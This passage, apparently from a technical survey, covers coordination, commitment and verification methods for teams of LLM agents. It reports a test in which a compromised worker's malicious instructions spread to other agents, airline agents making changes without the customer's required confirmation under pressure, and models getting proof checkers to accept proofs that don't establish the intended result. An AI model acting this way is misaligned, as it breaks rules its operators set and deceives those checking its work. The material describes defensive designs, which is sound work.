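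Tambe tested three kinds of team on simulated helicopter missions. Balanced teams used the formula, cautious teams always communicated, and reckless teams sent few messages or none. Tambe ran an attack mission with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, varying factors such as visibility and the cost of messages. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team never completed it. Under normal conditions, that team got stuck on the way because nobody sent a message that the others needed.

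In a transport mission, however, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. The balanced team was therefore still sending some messages it did not need. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, only the balanced team coped.

Cautious teams also slowed down as they grew. Running on a single computer, a team could not keep up with real time if it had more than six agents in the attack mission or seven in the transport mission. The rules transferred well between the two missions, since the transport teams used all 283 without adding any. A simulated football team used only 110, partly because its players could not recognise when a teammate had failed.

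STEAM relies on designers to estimate the costs and rates them only as low, medium or high. It also assumes that agents in the same place see the same things. Coding agents with separate copies of a repository don't, so they should usually assume that their partners have not noticed a change.

### The states of a commitment

To enforce a convention, the harness has to track what each agent is currently obliged to do. It can do this by recording each commitment as conditional, active, fulfilled, violated, cancelled or released. The table shows what puts each of the two commitments in A's plan into each state.

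| State | A owes B the new `load_user` | B owes A the matching login page |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Never, because A's promise has no condition | `test_missing_user` does not yet pass on the main branch |
| Active | The agents have agreed on the plan | The test passes |
| Fulfilled | The test passes within 30 steps | B merges a page that checks for `None`, after A's change |
| Violated | The 30 steps run out and the test still fails | The test passes, but B merges a page without the check |
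| Cancelled | A tells B that it will keep the error | B tells A that it will not write the page |
| Released | B tells A that it no longer needs `None` | A tells B that it no longer needs the page |

Writing out the states can reveal gaps in a plan. B's commitment has no deadline, so B could put off the page indefinitely without violating it. Adding "within 20 steps of the test passing" would fix this.

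Singh explains in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a commitment's debtor can cancel it and its creditor can release the debtor from it. The harness should therefore let only B release A from its promise. B can also assign the promise to another agent that takes over the login page, and A can delegate the work on `load_user`.

A cancellation is better for B than a violation because it gives B advance warning. If A cancels at step 10 instead of waiting until the deadline, B has 20 more steps to adapt. Under Singh's stricter standard, once a commitment is active, the debtor complies only by delivering the result. A convention can relax this standard by listing acceptable reasons for cancelling, such as discovering that another program needs the old behaviour.

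A revision can combine a cancellation with a new commitment. A could write, "I can't change `load_user`, because the billing script needs the error. I will add `find_user`, which returns `None` for a missing user, within 30 steps." If B accepts, it only has to change which function its page calls.

### When messages cross

Two agents can follow all of these rules and still disagree about which commitments exist. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, use the example of a bookseller, Bookie, who offers Alice a book for $12. Bookie gets no reply and repeats the offer while Alice's rejection is on its way. Alice receives the repeated offer after sending her rejection, so she thinks the offer still stands, but Bookie receives the rejection after repeating the offer and thinks it doesn't.

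In another case, Alice sends the money just as Bookie cancels. Alice paid before she heard about the cancellation, so she thinks Bookie owes her the book. Bookie cancelled before the money arrived, so he thinks he owes her nothing. They disagree even though neither has broken a rule and every message has arrived.

The agents could avoid this by waiting for an acknowledgement before any change takes effect. Chopra and Singh reject this solution because Bookie would then need Alice's approval to cancel. They propose that agents keep sending messages freely but interpret them differently:

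- Repeating an offer has no effect. Alice ignores the second offer, so both agree that she has rejected it. If Bookie wants to try again, he can add a new reference number or improve the offer, for example to two books for $12.
- If a rejection arrives before the offer, it still counts. This can happen when messages travel by different routes.
- A creditor that learns that the condition has been met must tell the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the result has been achieved must tell the creditor.
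- The agents decide beforehand whether payment or cancellation takes priority. If payment does, Bookie commits himself again when the money arrives. If cancellation does, Alice releases him when she hears of it.

Chopra and Singh prove that these rules keep agents aligned, meaning that whenever a creditor believes a commitment exists, the debtor does too. They treat the opposite mistake, in which a debtor thinks it owes something the creditor does not expect, as harmless. The proof applies once all messages have arrived and the agents have sent all required notices. It assumes that no message is lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in order. It also does not rule out cheating. If payment takes priority, Alice can read the cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages crossed.

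Suppose agent A has promised to keep returning `None` if agent B builds its page around that behavior, and B reports that the page is ready just as A cancels. Giving priority to the finished page protects B's work, but honoring the cancellation is safer if keeping the promise would break billing. If both agents use one harness, it can put all their messages in a single numbered log for both to apply in order. Agents from different companies may have no such log, so they need to agree in advance which message takes priority.

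### How often to reconsider

An agent has to discover that its plan no longer works before it can tell others, and every check takes time it could have spent on the plan. Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simple simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered at every step.

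When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. As the world changed faster, bold agents wasted more steps heading for holes that had already disappeared, and cautious agents could then do better if planning was quick. Jennings overstates the result by writing that bold agents did better in all cases.

A rough calculation shows how the best interval depends on the rate of change. Suppose that a check takes as long as *c* steps of work, that something makes the plan obsolete with a small probability *v* per step, and that all work after that is wasted until the next check. An agent that checks every *n* steps spends *c*/*n* of its time per step on checking. It also discovers a change *n*/2 steps late on average, which wastes *vn*/2 per step. The total is lowest when

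*n* = √(2*c*/*v*).

If a check takes as long as two steps and the plan becomes obsolete about once every 100 steps, the agent should check every 20 steps. If the plan becomes obsolete four times as often, the agent should check every 10 steps.

Kinny and Georgeff's agents worked alone, so a change of plan affected no other agent. When A revises an announced plan, B and every other agent that relied on it have to revise their own. A should therefore need a stronger reason to change an announced plan than to change a private one, and a slightly neater design for `load_user` would not be enough.

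The harness can also alert B when A's plan changes, so that B doesn't have to check at regular intervals. B should still check just before any step that is hard to undo, such as merging the page.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

Agents with a shared goal have no reason to charge each other for changing plans. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) notes that in the original Contract Net, a manager could cancel a half-finished task without compensation because the contractor did not mind losing its effort. Agents that work for different owners do care about that loss, but if their contracts are fully binding, neither can take a better opportunity that comes up later.

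Sandholm and Lesser propose a "leveled commitment contract", which either agent can leave for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A low penalty makes the commitment weak, and a very high one makes it effectively binding. A contract could instead list every event that would change what the agents owe, but there may be too many combinations of events to list, and an agent that is the only one to observe an event may lie about it.

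In their example, a buyer needs a job done and a seller can do it. The buyer may later find another seller, at a price that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller may find another buyer, who will pay anywhere from 0 to 110. If they wait, the buyer will pay 50 on average and the seller will receive 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the buyer won't agree to more than 50 and the seller won't accept less than 55.

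Now suppose that they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the buyer leaves and 20 if the seller does. The seller has to decide first. If the seller stays, the buyer leaves for any outside price below 22.5, since such a price plus the penalty is still less than 52.5. This happens 22.5% of the time. The seller leaves for any outside offer above about 87, which happens 21% of the time. The averages, including penalties, are better for both:

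| | No contract | Contract with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 50 | 45.8 |
| Seller receives | 55 | 61.7 |

Both agents gain because the contract gives each of them a price to fall back on, while either can still withdraw to take an unusually good offer. An agent that withdraws pays a penalty, which compensates the other.

The seller waits for an offer of 87, even though anything above 72.5 would cover the price and the penalty, because the buyer may leave first and pay the seller a penalty. Suppose the seller has an offer of 80. Leaving would bring in 60 after the penalty. If the seller stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave, in which case the seller gets 30 from the buyer and the 80 from outside. Otherwise the seller gets 52.5. Staying is therefore worth 65.4 on average. As a result, agents sometimes keep a contract when ending it would give the two sides more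 in total. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with penalties can still benefit both sides.

The example assumes that both agents know how likely each outside offer is. Real agents would have to estimate these probabilities and also choose the penalties. In experiments by An and Lesser (2011), agents that negotiated the penalty together with the price achieved higher total welfare than agents whose penalties were set from outside.

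For coding agents, the penalty could be a transfer of computing budget, which works only if someone can enforce it. If A's penalty equals the budget B would need to redo the affected work, A has a reason to withdraw only when it gains more than B loses. The penalty should therefore grow as B builds more of its page.

### Version checks in drone traffic

Drone traffic management has a way to stop an agent from acting on a plan that someone else has since changed. Standard F3548-21, from the standards body ASTM (2021), covers service suppliers, the companies that provide traffic services to drone operators. Among other tasks, these companies detect conflicts between planned flights. The standard calls a flight plan an "operational intent".

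Suppliers exchange these plans using a shared discovery service. CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024) describes an open-source version of this service from the InterUSS project. Each plan has a version number, which changes when the plan does. A supplier gets the number and the plan's details from whichever supplier manages that flight.

Suppose that supplier X wants to file a flight that overlaps with an existing one:

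1. X asks the discovery service which plans exist in that airspace and obtains their details and version numbers.
2. X plans its flight around them and files it together with those numbers.
3. If another supplier has changed its plan in the meantime, X's number for it is out of date. The service rejects the filing and lists the plans for which X does not have the current number.
4. X gets the new details, revises its flight if necessary and files again.

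A published test report from InterUSS confirms the central step. The test files one plan and then tries to file an overlapping one without the first plan's version number. The service rejected the second filing and listed the conflicting plan in its reply, as the test requires.

The numbers show that X has obtained the current plans. They don't show whether its route avoids those plans or who should give way. ASTM is working on this in *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, whose topics include priority, negotiation, fairness and more flexibility to allow conflicts where regulations permit them.

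A harness for coding agents could use the same check. It would number each version of A's plan and, when B merges the login page, require B to give the number of the version it relied on. If B gives version 3 and A has since declared version 4, the harness would reject the merge and send B the new plan. This would catch agents that never open their messages, like some in the experiments of Mediratta and colleagues. An agent could still copy the right number without using the plan, so the merged code needs tests as well.

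The check comes too late if A changes its plan after B has merged. But the harness will have recorded that B relied on version 3, so A can find out which agents it has to tell before it withdraws the plan.

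## Checking plans and their execution by machine

A current version number shows that B has A's latest plan, but B still can't tell whether the plan is sound or whether A has carried it out. A program can check some of this. People who call a plan "verifiable" can mean any of three claims:

- The plan would work if the agents followed it. A program can check this before anyone starts, for example by finding that the login page would go live before the function it needs.
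- The agent will follow the plan. This is a claim about choices the agent has not made yet, so no inspection of the plan can settle it. It depends on the agent's incentives, its record and any device that binds it, such as disclosed code.
- The agent has followed the plan. A program can check this by comparing the plan with what the agent did, as GenCoord does when it reads both inventories to confirm a delivery.

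Agent A may ignore a sound plan or follow one that breaks the billing script. A builder therefore needs to know whether a tool checks that the plan is sound or that A follows it.

### Declarations that the harness enforces

In *AECP* (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol), Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that compares what coding agents declared with what they wrote, while the agents are still working. Agents must fill in structured records, called artifacts, instead of sending each other free-form messages, and the harness acts on these records.

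A lead agent first turns a program's specification into a list of modules, stating each module's purpose, what it provides to the others and which ones it depends on. Each module has one owner, and the owners work in parallel in a shared workspace.

A worker that discovers something useful can record it as a knowledge artifact, which contains the finding, the code it applies to and, optionally, a short test called a witness. In the paper's example, one worker records that `getUserProfile` returns `None` for a user who does not exist. When another worker opens that function, the harness shows it the finding along with the code. The second worker doesn't have to remember a message from many steps earlier, as some of the CooperBench agents may have failed to do.

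The harness runs any witness before it publishes a finding. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, it rejected 14% of attempted publications because the witness failed. A language model that read the logs judged that workers used 36% of the findings they received. Findings with a successful witness made up 71% of those delivered and 88% of those used, so workers used about 45% of the checked findings and 15% of the unchecked ones. The checked findings may also have been more specific, which could explain part of this difference.

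Contract artifacts deal with interfaces:

1. The owner of a module declares the functions and classes it will offer, including their parameters, return types and attributes.
2. The harness generates a stub, a placeholder file with the right names and parameters, in the place where the finished module will go. Other workers can import it and write code that uses it, although calling an unfinished function raises an error.
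3. Workers register the declared functions they rely on.
4. When the owner submits its module, the harness compares the code with the latest declaration and rejects any definite mismatch.
5. If the owner revises the declaration, the harness marks every worker that relies on a changed function as "stale". A stale worker can't finish its task until it has read the new declaration and registered again.

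The comparison is static, meaning the harness analyzes the code without running it. Each property can pass, fail or remain undecided. For example, the checker can't determine what a function returns if the value comes from another function. Only a failure blocks the submission. In the Opus 4.6 runs, the checker rejected 16% of submissions.

### The `load_user` change under AECP

The AECP experiments built new programs from nothing, whereas `load_user` already exists. The harness would not replace A's existing file with a stub, so B would go on importing the old function. The other rules can still apply. Suppose the declaration says that `load_user(name)` returns a `User`, and B has registered that its page relies on it. The published rules then lead to these results:

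| What the agents do | How the harness responds |
|---|---|
| A renames the function or adds a required argument without changing the declaration | Rejects A's code |
| A writes `return None` for a missing user without changing the declaration | Rejects A's code, because `None` contradicts `User` |
| A writes `return users.get(name)`, which also gives `None` for a missing user | Can't decide, so accepts A's code |
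| A changes the declaration to "`User` or `None`" | Marks B as stale until it reads the new version |
| B reads the new version, but its page still only catches the old error | Lets B finish |
| A declares "`User` or `None`", but the function still raises the error | Accepts A's code |

The stale mark helps most, because B's original mistake was not knowing about the change. If A declares the new return type, B has to look at it before finishing. If A forgets to declare it, the checker may detect the change, but only if A writes `None` explicitly.

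AECP misses the two failures that matter once both agents know the plan: B can read the declaration and ignore it, and A can write code that behaves differently from what it declared. The declaration has no separate field for the errors a function may raise, so a check of types and parameters can't detect whether the function still raises `UserNotFound`.

The checker doesn't compare default values either. On CooperBench, the Jinja pair failed because one agent turned `case_sensitive` on by default, and AECP would have accepted that code. After merging the code, a builder still needs to run `test_missing_user` and a test that enters an unknown name on the login page.

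### What AECP gained and where the gains came from

Xue and colleagues tested AECP on 172 Python projects from the benchmarks Doc2Repo, NL2Repo and CodeProjectEval. The agents start each task with a written specification and an empty folder, and tests then measure how much of the finished program works. The researchers used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and ran every combination three times.

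They compared AECP with a single agent and two other kinds of team. In one, the workers exchanged free-form messages. In the other, the workers worked in isolation while a manager merged and tested their code piece by piece. All the teams had three workers and used the same plan and division of work.

| Arrangement | Average test pass rate | AECP's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 47.1% | 10.6% |
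| Team with free-form messages | about 40.6% | 28.2% |
| Team with a manager who merges | about 48.0% | 8.5% |
| AECP | 52.1% | |

The gains in the last column are relative. In percentage points, AECP was 5.0 ahead of the single agent and about 11.5 ahead of the team with free-form messages. The messaging team did worse than the single agent, as pairs did on CooperBench, so more than half of AECP's lead over that team only makes up for what the team had lost by dividing the work.

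AECP took 16.5% less time than the team with free-form messages and 24.9% less than the team with a manager. It used 46% more tokens than the single agent. The researchers note that the single agent stopped before reaching its limit in 97% of runs, so raising the limit would not have helped it. But the extra tokens might have been enough for a second attempt or a review.

AECP scored highest or tied for highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though some differences were small. With Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo, for example, AECP scored 68% and the single agent 65%, and both scores varied by three or four points between runs.

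The experiments don't show which part of AECP raised the pass rate. Xue and colleagues added its mechanisms in stages to the team with a manager, using Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, but reported only the effect on token usage. Adding a shared workspace and knowledge artifacts cut usage from 12.31 million tokens to 9.17 million, and adding contract artifacts cut it further to 7.96 million. The workspace and knowledge artifacts were added together, so the first reduction could come from either or both.

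Other comparisons are more useful for deciding when to use such a system:

- **Difficulty.** In a single run with Opus 4.6, one agent did best on easy projects and was slightly ahead on medium ones. AECP did best on hard projects.
- **Team size.** When Opus 4.8 chose the number of workers itself, it assigned one worker to 39 of 104 projects, including all the easy ones. The average time fell from 786 to 639 seconds, and the average score stayed at 66%.
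- **Models.** With DeepSeek in every role, the score on NL2Repo was 42.5% at $0.12 per project. Using Opus 4.8 as the leader raised this to 50.2% at $0.69, and also using it for the workers gave 68.0% at $2.03.
- **Reasoning.** Letting Opus 4.8 reason for longer raised the free-form team from 51% to 55% and AECP from 68% to 69%, so extra thought did not replace the harness.

The researchers compromised one worker in each of 20 attack cases. Its malicious instructions reached other workers in 19 cases with free-form messages and in none under AECP. However, the attack relied on the message channel that AECP removes, and the researchers did not test instructions hidden in artifacts or shared code.

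### Conversations that cannot get stuck

The order of messages can go wrong even when every message is accurate. Suppose A won't change `load_user` until it hears whether B objects to the plan. B has no objection, so it sends nothing and waits for the new function. Both wait forever, although each is following sensible instructions.

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prevent this by having a developer write the whole exchange as one program. Their language is based on message sequence charts, a standard way of drawing who sends what to whom. The exchange between A and B could look like this:

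```
act A: spec = describe_change()
msg A(spec) -> B(spec)
act B: (objects, reason) = review(spec)
if objects@B then {
    msg B(reason) -> A(reason)
    act A: spec = revise(spec, reason)
    msg A(spec) -> B(spec)
} else { epsilon }
act A: branch = change_function(spec)
msg A(branch) -> B(branch)
act B: page = write_page(spec, branch)
```

Here `act` is a step that one agent carries out alone, usually by calling a model or a tool, and `msg` sends a message. The condition `objects@B` means B alone decides which branch to take, and `epsilon` means nothing happens.

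Software then produces one program for A and another for B, each with only the steps that involve that agent. This is called projection. The software also adds a control message wherever one agent's decision affects what another must do. In this example, B tells A which branch it has chosen even when it has no objection, so A doesn't have to guess what B's silence means.

Such messages are sometimes unavoidable. Bollig and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin until it shows tails, while a second agent must take one step per round. The second agent can't see the coin, so it knows when to stop only if the first agent tells it.

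The researchers proved that the resulting programs are deadlock-free, meaning that the agents can complete a run from any point they reach. The proof builds up from single steps to longer programs. The hardest case is a sequence of two stages, because A may already have started the second while B is still in the first. They showed that B can always finish the first stage in a way that fits whatever A has done in the second. Lean checked all the proofs.

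The guarantee assumes that loops end and that every model call eventually returns. It covers only waiting for messages, so an agent can still get stuck inside one of its own steps, for example while waiting for a file lock. It also doesn't cover what the agents produce. `write_page` could return a page that catches the old error, and the exchange would still finish correctly.

A language model can write the shared program too. In a small test, models had to split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*) among three calculators. If *x* was 3, the fraction would divide by zero, and the rules required the whole answer to be 0. GPT-4.1, an old model, wrote ten programs that all passed the structural checks on the first attempt and ran to the end. Four of them returned −10 because they replaced only the fraction with 0. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the checks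 still could not detect them.

### Withholding tools until a step is allowed

In that system, ordinary code controls the order of the exchange and the models only fill in individual steps. Many agents instead choose their own next tool call, so they can skip a step their instructions require.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) divides a conversation into states and offers the model only the tools that the current state allows. For example, an airline agent has one state for chatting and another for a confirmed request. It can look up bookings in both, but the tools that change a booking appear only when the customer's latest message contains "yes" or a similar word. Before an agent runs, the library also checks that the agent can reach an end state from every state.

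Sikaroudi compared this agent with a standard one on 50 airline tasks. The standard agent could use every tool at any time and was instructed to get an explicit "yes" before making any change. The simulated customers pushed back when first asked to confirm, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking", and confirmed only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Measure | Standard agent | Concordat agent |
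|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tasks with an unconfirmed change | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Runs with an unconfirmed change | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Runs completed | 112 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The two zeros are guaranteed, because the same keyword test unlocks the tools and counts the violations. A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools. The better evidence is that the standard agents broke a clearly stated rule in about a quarter of cases, and that blocking them did not significantly reduce the number of completed tasks.

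Ordinary testing could easily have missed these violations. When customers were cooperative, the standard Haiku agent confirmed every change. Under pressure, 13 tasks in the first Haiku run had an unconfirmed change, but 8 of them still received full marks because the final booking matched what the benchmark expected.

Blocking an action can also cause problems. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent completed, the Concordat agent passed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to explain that it needed a "yes" and ask again. In the later GPT-4.1 run, the Concordat agent transferred customers less often than the standard agent did, but the model had also changed, so the instruction may not be the reason.

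Nobody has tested Concordat on agents that coordinate with each other, but a harness could use the same idea. It could withhold B's merge tool until `test_missing_user` passes on the main branch. That condition is more reliable than a keyword because a program can check it directly. This would stop B from merging too early, but it wouldn't ensure that B writes the right check.

### Validators and proofs

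Planning researchers usually describe problems in the language PDDL, a successor to STRIPS. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives VAL as an example of a program that validates PDDL plans.

The validator itself could contain a mistake. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a validator from 2018 that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle.

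A validator checks one plan at a time. If agents will do the same kind of job repeatedly, a builder may prefer a procedure that produces a valid plan every time. Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write such procedures for 13 standard planning problems, then prove in Lean that each procedure always works. In one problem, a man has to walk down a one-way path from a shed to a gate and tighten all the loose nuts there. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The procedure picks up every spanner on the way and uses a different one for each nut.

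The model proved 12 of the 13 procedures correct, and writing a procedure and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes. The unproven procedure, for a transport problem, still solved every test case the researchers tried. Each proof covers infinitely many problems, of which tests can check only some.

Models sometimes get a proof checker to accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result. Stein and colleagues therefore banned new notation and extra assumptions, and required the theorem to appear exactly as they had stated it. They also rebuilt every finished proof from scratch and ran Lean's separate checker on it. An agent that receives a proof from another should do the same, because the sender's claim that Lean accepted the proof also needs to be verified.

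A proof that a plan would work doesn't make the agent follow it, so *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs about plans with checks on their execution. A model writes a plan with branches, and a verifier called Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys a set of rules on every possible path. In one example, an agent's plan for cancelling a flight looks up the booking, checks that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. One rule requires the agent first to confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. The verifier lists the calls along each path and compares the list with the rules at the end. It finds a path that cancels the booking without confirming this, so it rejects the plan before any tool has run, when nothing has to be undone, and reports the broken rule to the model.

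While the agent carries out the plan, a monitor compares each proposed call with the same rules and blocks any that would break them. The researchers added these parts one by one and counted violations on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 13 | 27 |
| Verifier checks the plan | 10 | 24 |
| Model also builds the plan from verified parts | 12 | 22 |
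| Monitor also checks each call | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plans prevented few violations. Some plans passed only part of the verification, and agents could also depart from plans that had passed all of it. With verified parts, GPT-5.4 mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 cases, so most of its 12 remaining violations probably happened because it didn't follow the plan.

The verified plan still has two advantages over a monitor alone. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent another way to continue. The verifier can also enforce rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks bad calls can't enforce such rules, because no single call breaks them.

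With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA raised the share of completed airline tasks from 64% to 88%. On a set of longer tasks with files and documents, the share fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, but the unguarded agent completed only 11.6% of these tasks without a violation. The comparison didn't include a version with the monitor and an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from verification.

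The verifier could use the rule about when B may merge its login page to reject a plan in which B merges too early, and the monitor could use the same rule to block the merge if B tried it anyway.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a proof shows only that code is correct relative to a specification and its assumptions. Suppose the specification for `load_user` requires it to return `None` for any name not in the database and never raise an error. A writes a function that also returns `None` when it can't reach the database. A machine could prove that this function meets the specification, but during the next database failure, the login page would show every user a message that their account doesn't exist.

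GenCoord had the same problem when its rules accepted plans that gave the crafting to the wrong agent. The problem can occur even when people write rules carefully. He et al. spent a few hours per benchmark turning written policies into formal rules with a model's help and checking the rules by hand. When they later audited their results, they still found missing or incorrect rules.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected writing correct specifications to become the main difficulty as proofs became automatic. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supports him. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues and found that a quarter of the patches that passed ordinary tests were provably wrong. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56%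 of its specifications passed an audit.

Models have also had trouble describing planning problems. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, models tested on Planetarium, an older benchmark, usually wrote valid PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it described the right problem. In most of those cases, a validator would have checked plans against the wrong problem. Newer models may do better.

A model given faulty code may copy the fault into the specification it writes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for programs, some of them incorrect. When an incorrect program passed verification, it was usually because its code had misled the model, and less often because the specification was too weak. If A writes `load_user` first and then derives a specification from it, a mistake in the code may therefore pass verification.

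It is safer to write the specification from the original request before anyone writes the function. B should help, because it knows what the login page needs. The agents can then test the specification on deliberately wrong versions of `load_user`, such as one that returns `None` for every name and one that returns `None` when the database is down. If either version satisfies the specification, the specification is incomplete.

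## Binding agents to their plans

An agent may gain by dropping even a sound plan, as Susan would if she promised high effort in the prisoner's dilemma. She and Roberto need a commitment device, which is anything that penalizes or prevents breaking an announced plan. A fine would penalize Susan for breaking her promise. Software could prevent her from breaking it by blocking the action, and a published program could do so by acting in her place.

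### How large a fine has to be

Suppose Susan and Roberto each agree to pay a fine *F* for low effort. If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 7 by keeping her promise to do the same and 8 − *F* by breaking it. If he doesn't, she gets 5 by keeping it and 6 − *F* by breaking it. If *F* is above 1, she does better by keeping her promise in both cases, so Roberto can believe her.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same game with 8 subtracted from every payoff. In their version, a player who slacks pays 1.5 to the other player. In Susan and Roberto's numbers, the game becomes:

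| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 6.5, 6.5 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 6.5, 6.5 | 6, 6 |

If both slack, the fines cancel out. Both players should sign this contract, because each expects 6 without it and 7 with it.

A judge may not notice every breach. If it detects a breach with probability *p*, Susan expects to pay only *pF* for slacking, so the fine must be above 1/*p*. For example, if the judge catches one breach in four, the fine must be above 4. If the judge also fines honest agents by mistake with probability *e*, the fine must be above 1/(*p* − *e*). When *p* is 50% and *e* is 10%, the fine must be above 2.5 instead of 2. If the judge fines honest and dishonest agents equally often, no fine will deter slacking.

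For a fine to work, someone must also care about paying it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that legal obligations would not by themselves give an AI agent a reason to care about breaking them. In practice, a fine mainly gives the agent's developer a reason to deploy a reliable agent. It may also influence the agent if the developer has told it to protect its budget.

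### Who holds the deposit and judges the breach

A developer may delete an agent when its task ends, so collecting a deposit before the work starts is safer. If A and B share a harness, the harness can set aside part of each agent's computing budget. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) calls such deposits "compute bonds". It also suggests having a third party hold an agent's payment in escrow until someone has verified the work, and making the penalty proportional to the severity of the breach.

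B should not hold A's deposit or judge A's work if B would receive the fine, because B would then gain by falsely reporting a breach. An outside judge can also have its own interests. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites research on auctioneers who exploit what they learn from bidders, which makes many standard auction rules unworkable. The judge should therefore apply a rule both sides agreed on and receive the same fee whatever it decides. For `load_user`, the judge can be a program that runs `test_missing_user` on the main branch at the deadline.

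Other promises require human judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming the arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period for valuable agreements in advance. People could then contest or undo an agreement, but far more slowly than agents can make new ones.

### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested whether it matters how agents write down their agreement. Two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each one. One player had only red chips for these squares and the other only blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player could promise to pay for its partner's later move. Across six models, players failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku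 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. These figures include cases where the player had run out of chips.

In other games, the players could negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In the code version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and the player who would pay for each. Both players had to accept the list, and the software made the payments automatically. A player that had no chip left for a payment scored 0. In the natural-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

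On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two. Players with code contracts usually arranged the remaining help through ordinary promises. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many extra deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. The short list in a code contract may make it easier for an agent to see what is missing.

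On boards where only one player needed help, the code contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Five of the six models played each board only once per type of contract, so results for individual models are uncertain.

### Blocking the breach

Ciliberto and colleagues designed a system that stops an agent before it breaks a contract, because a fine cannot undo harm such as a leaked passport. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets only the consulate receive the passport.

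The agency's agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros. With every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects the contract, and the Airlock refuses any call without a valid proof. If a hotel pays the agency a commission but has a rating of only 5, the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, so the Airlock refuses it. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

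No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so when the two sides sign, they choose a model and a prompt to judge it. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation, which checks what software a computer is running, to confirm that the Airlock is the version they agreed on. They don't have to inspect each other's models.

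This protects the family even from a malicious agent, if the contract and the tool descriptions are correct. But it can't make the agent do the work. An agent that does nothing breaks none of the limits, and the family gets its money back but has no trip. Similarly, a harness can reject a version of `load_user` that fails its test, but A still needs a reason to write one that passes.

### Programs that read each other

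Susan could also let a program decide for her, show the program to Roberto and give up the power to change it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which every player does this. Each program receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this program forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself:

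```python
def clique_bot(my_code, other_code):
    if other_code == my_code:
        return "high effort"
    return "low effort"
```

If Susan and Roberto both submit this program, they get 7 each. If Roberto submits anything else, Susan's program slacks and he gets at most 6. So neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and no one collects a fine.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that it is fragile. If Roberto's developer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, and both slack. Susan could give her program a list of other versions to accept, but someone would have to find and approve every version in advance.

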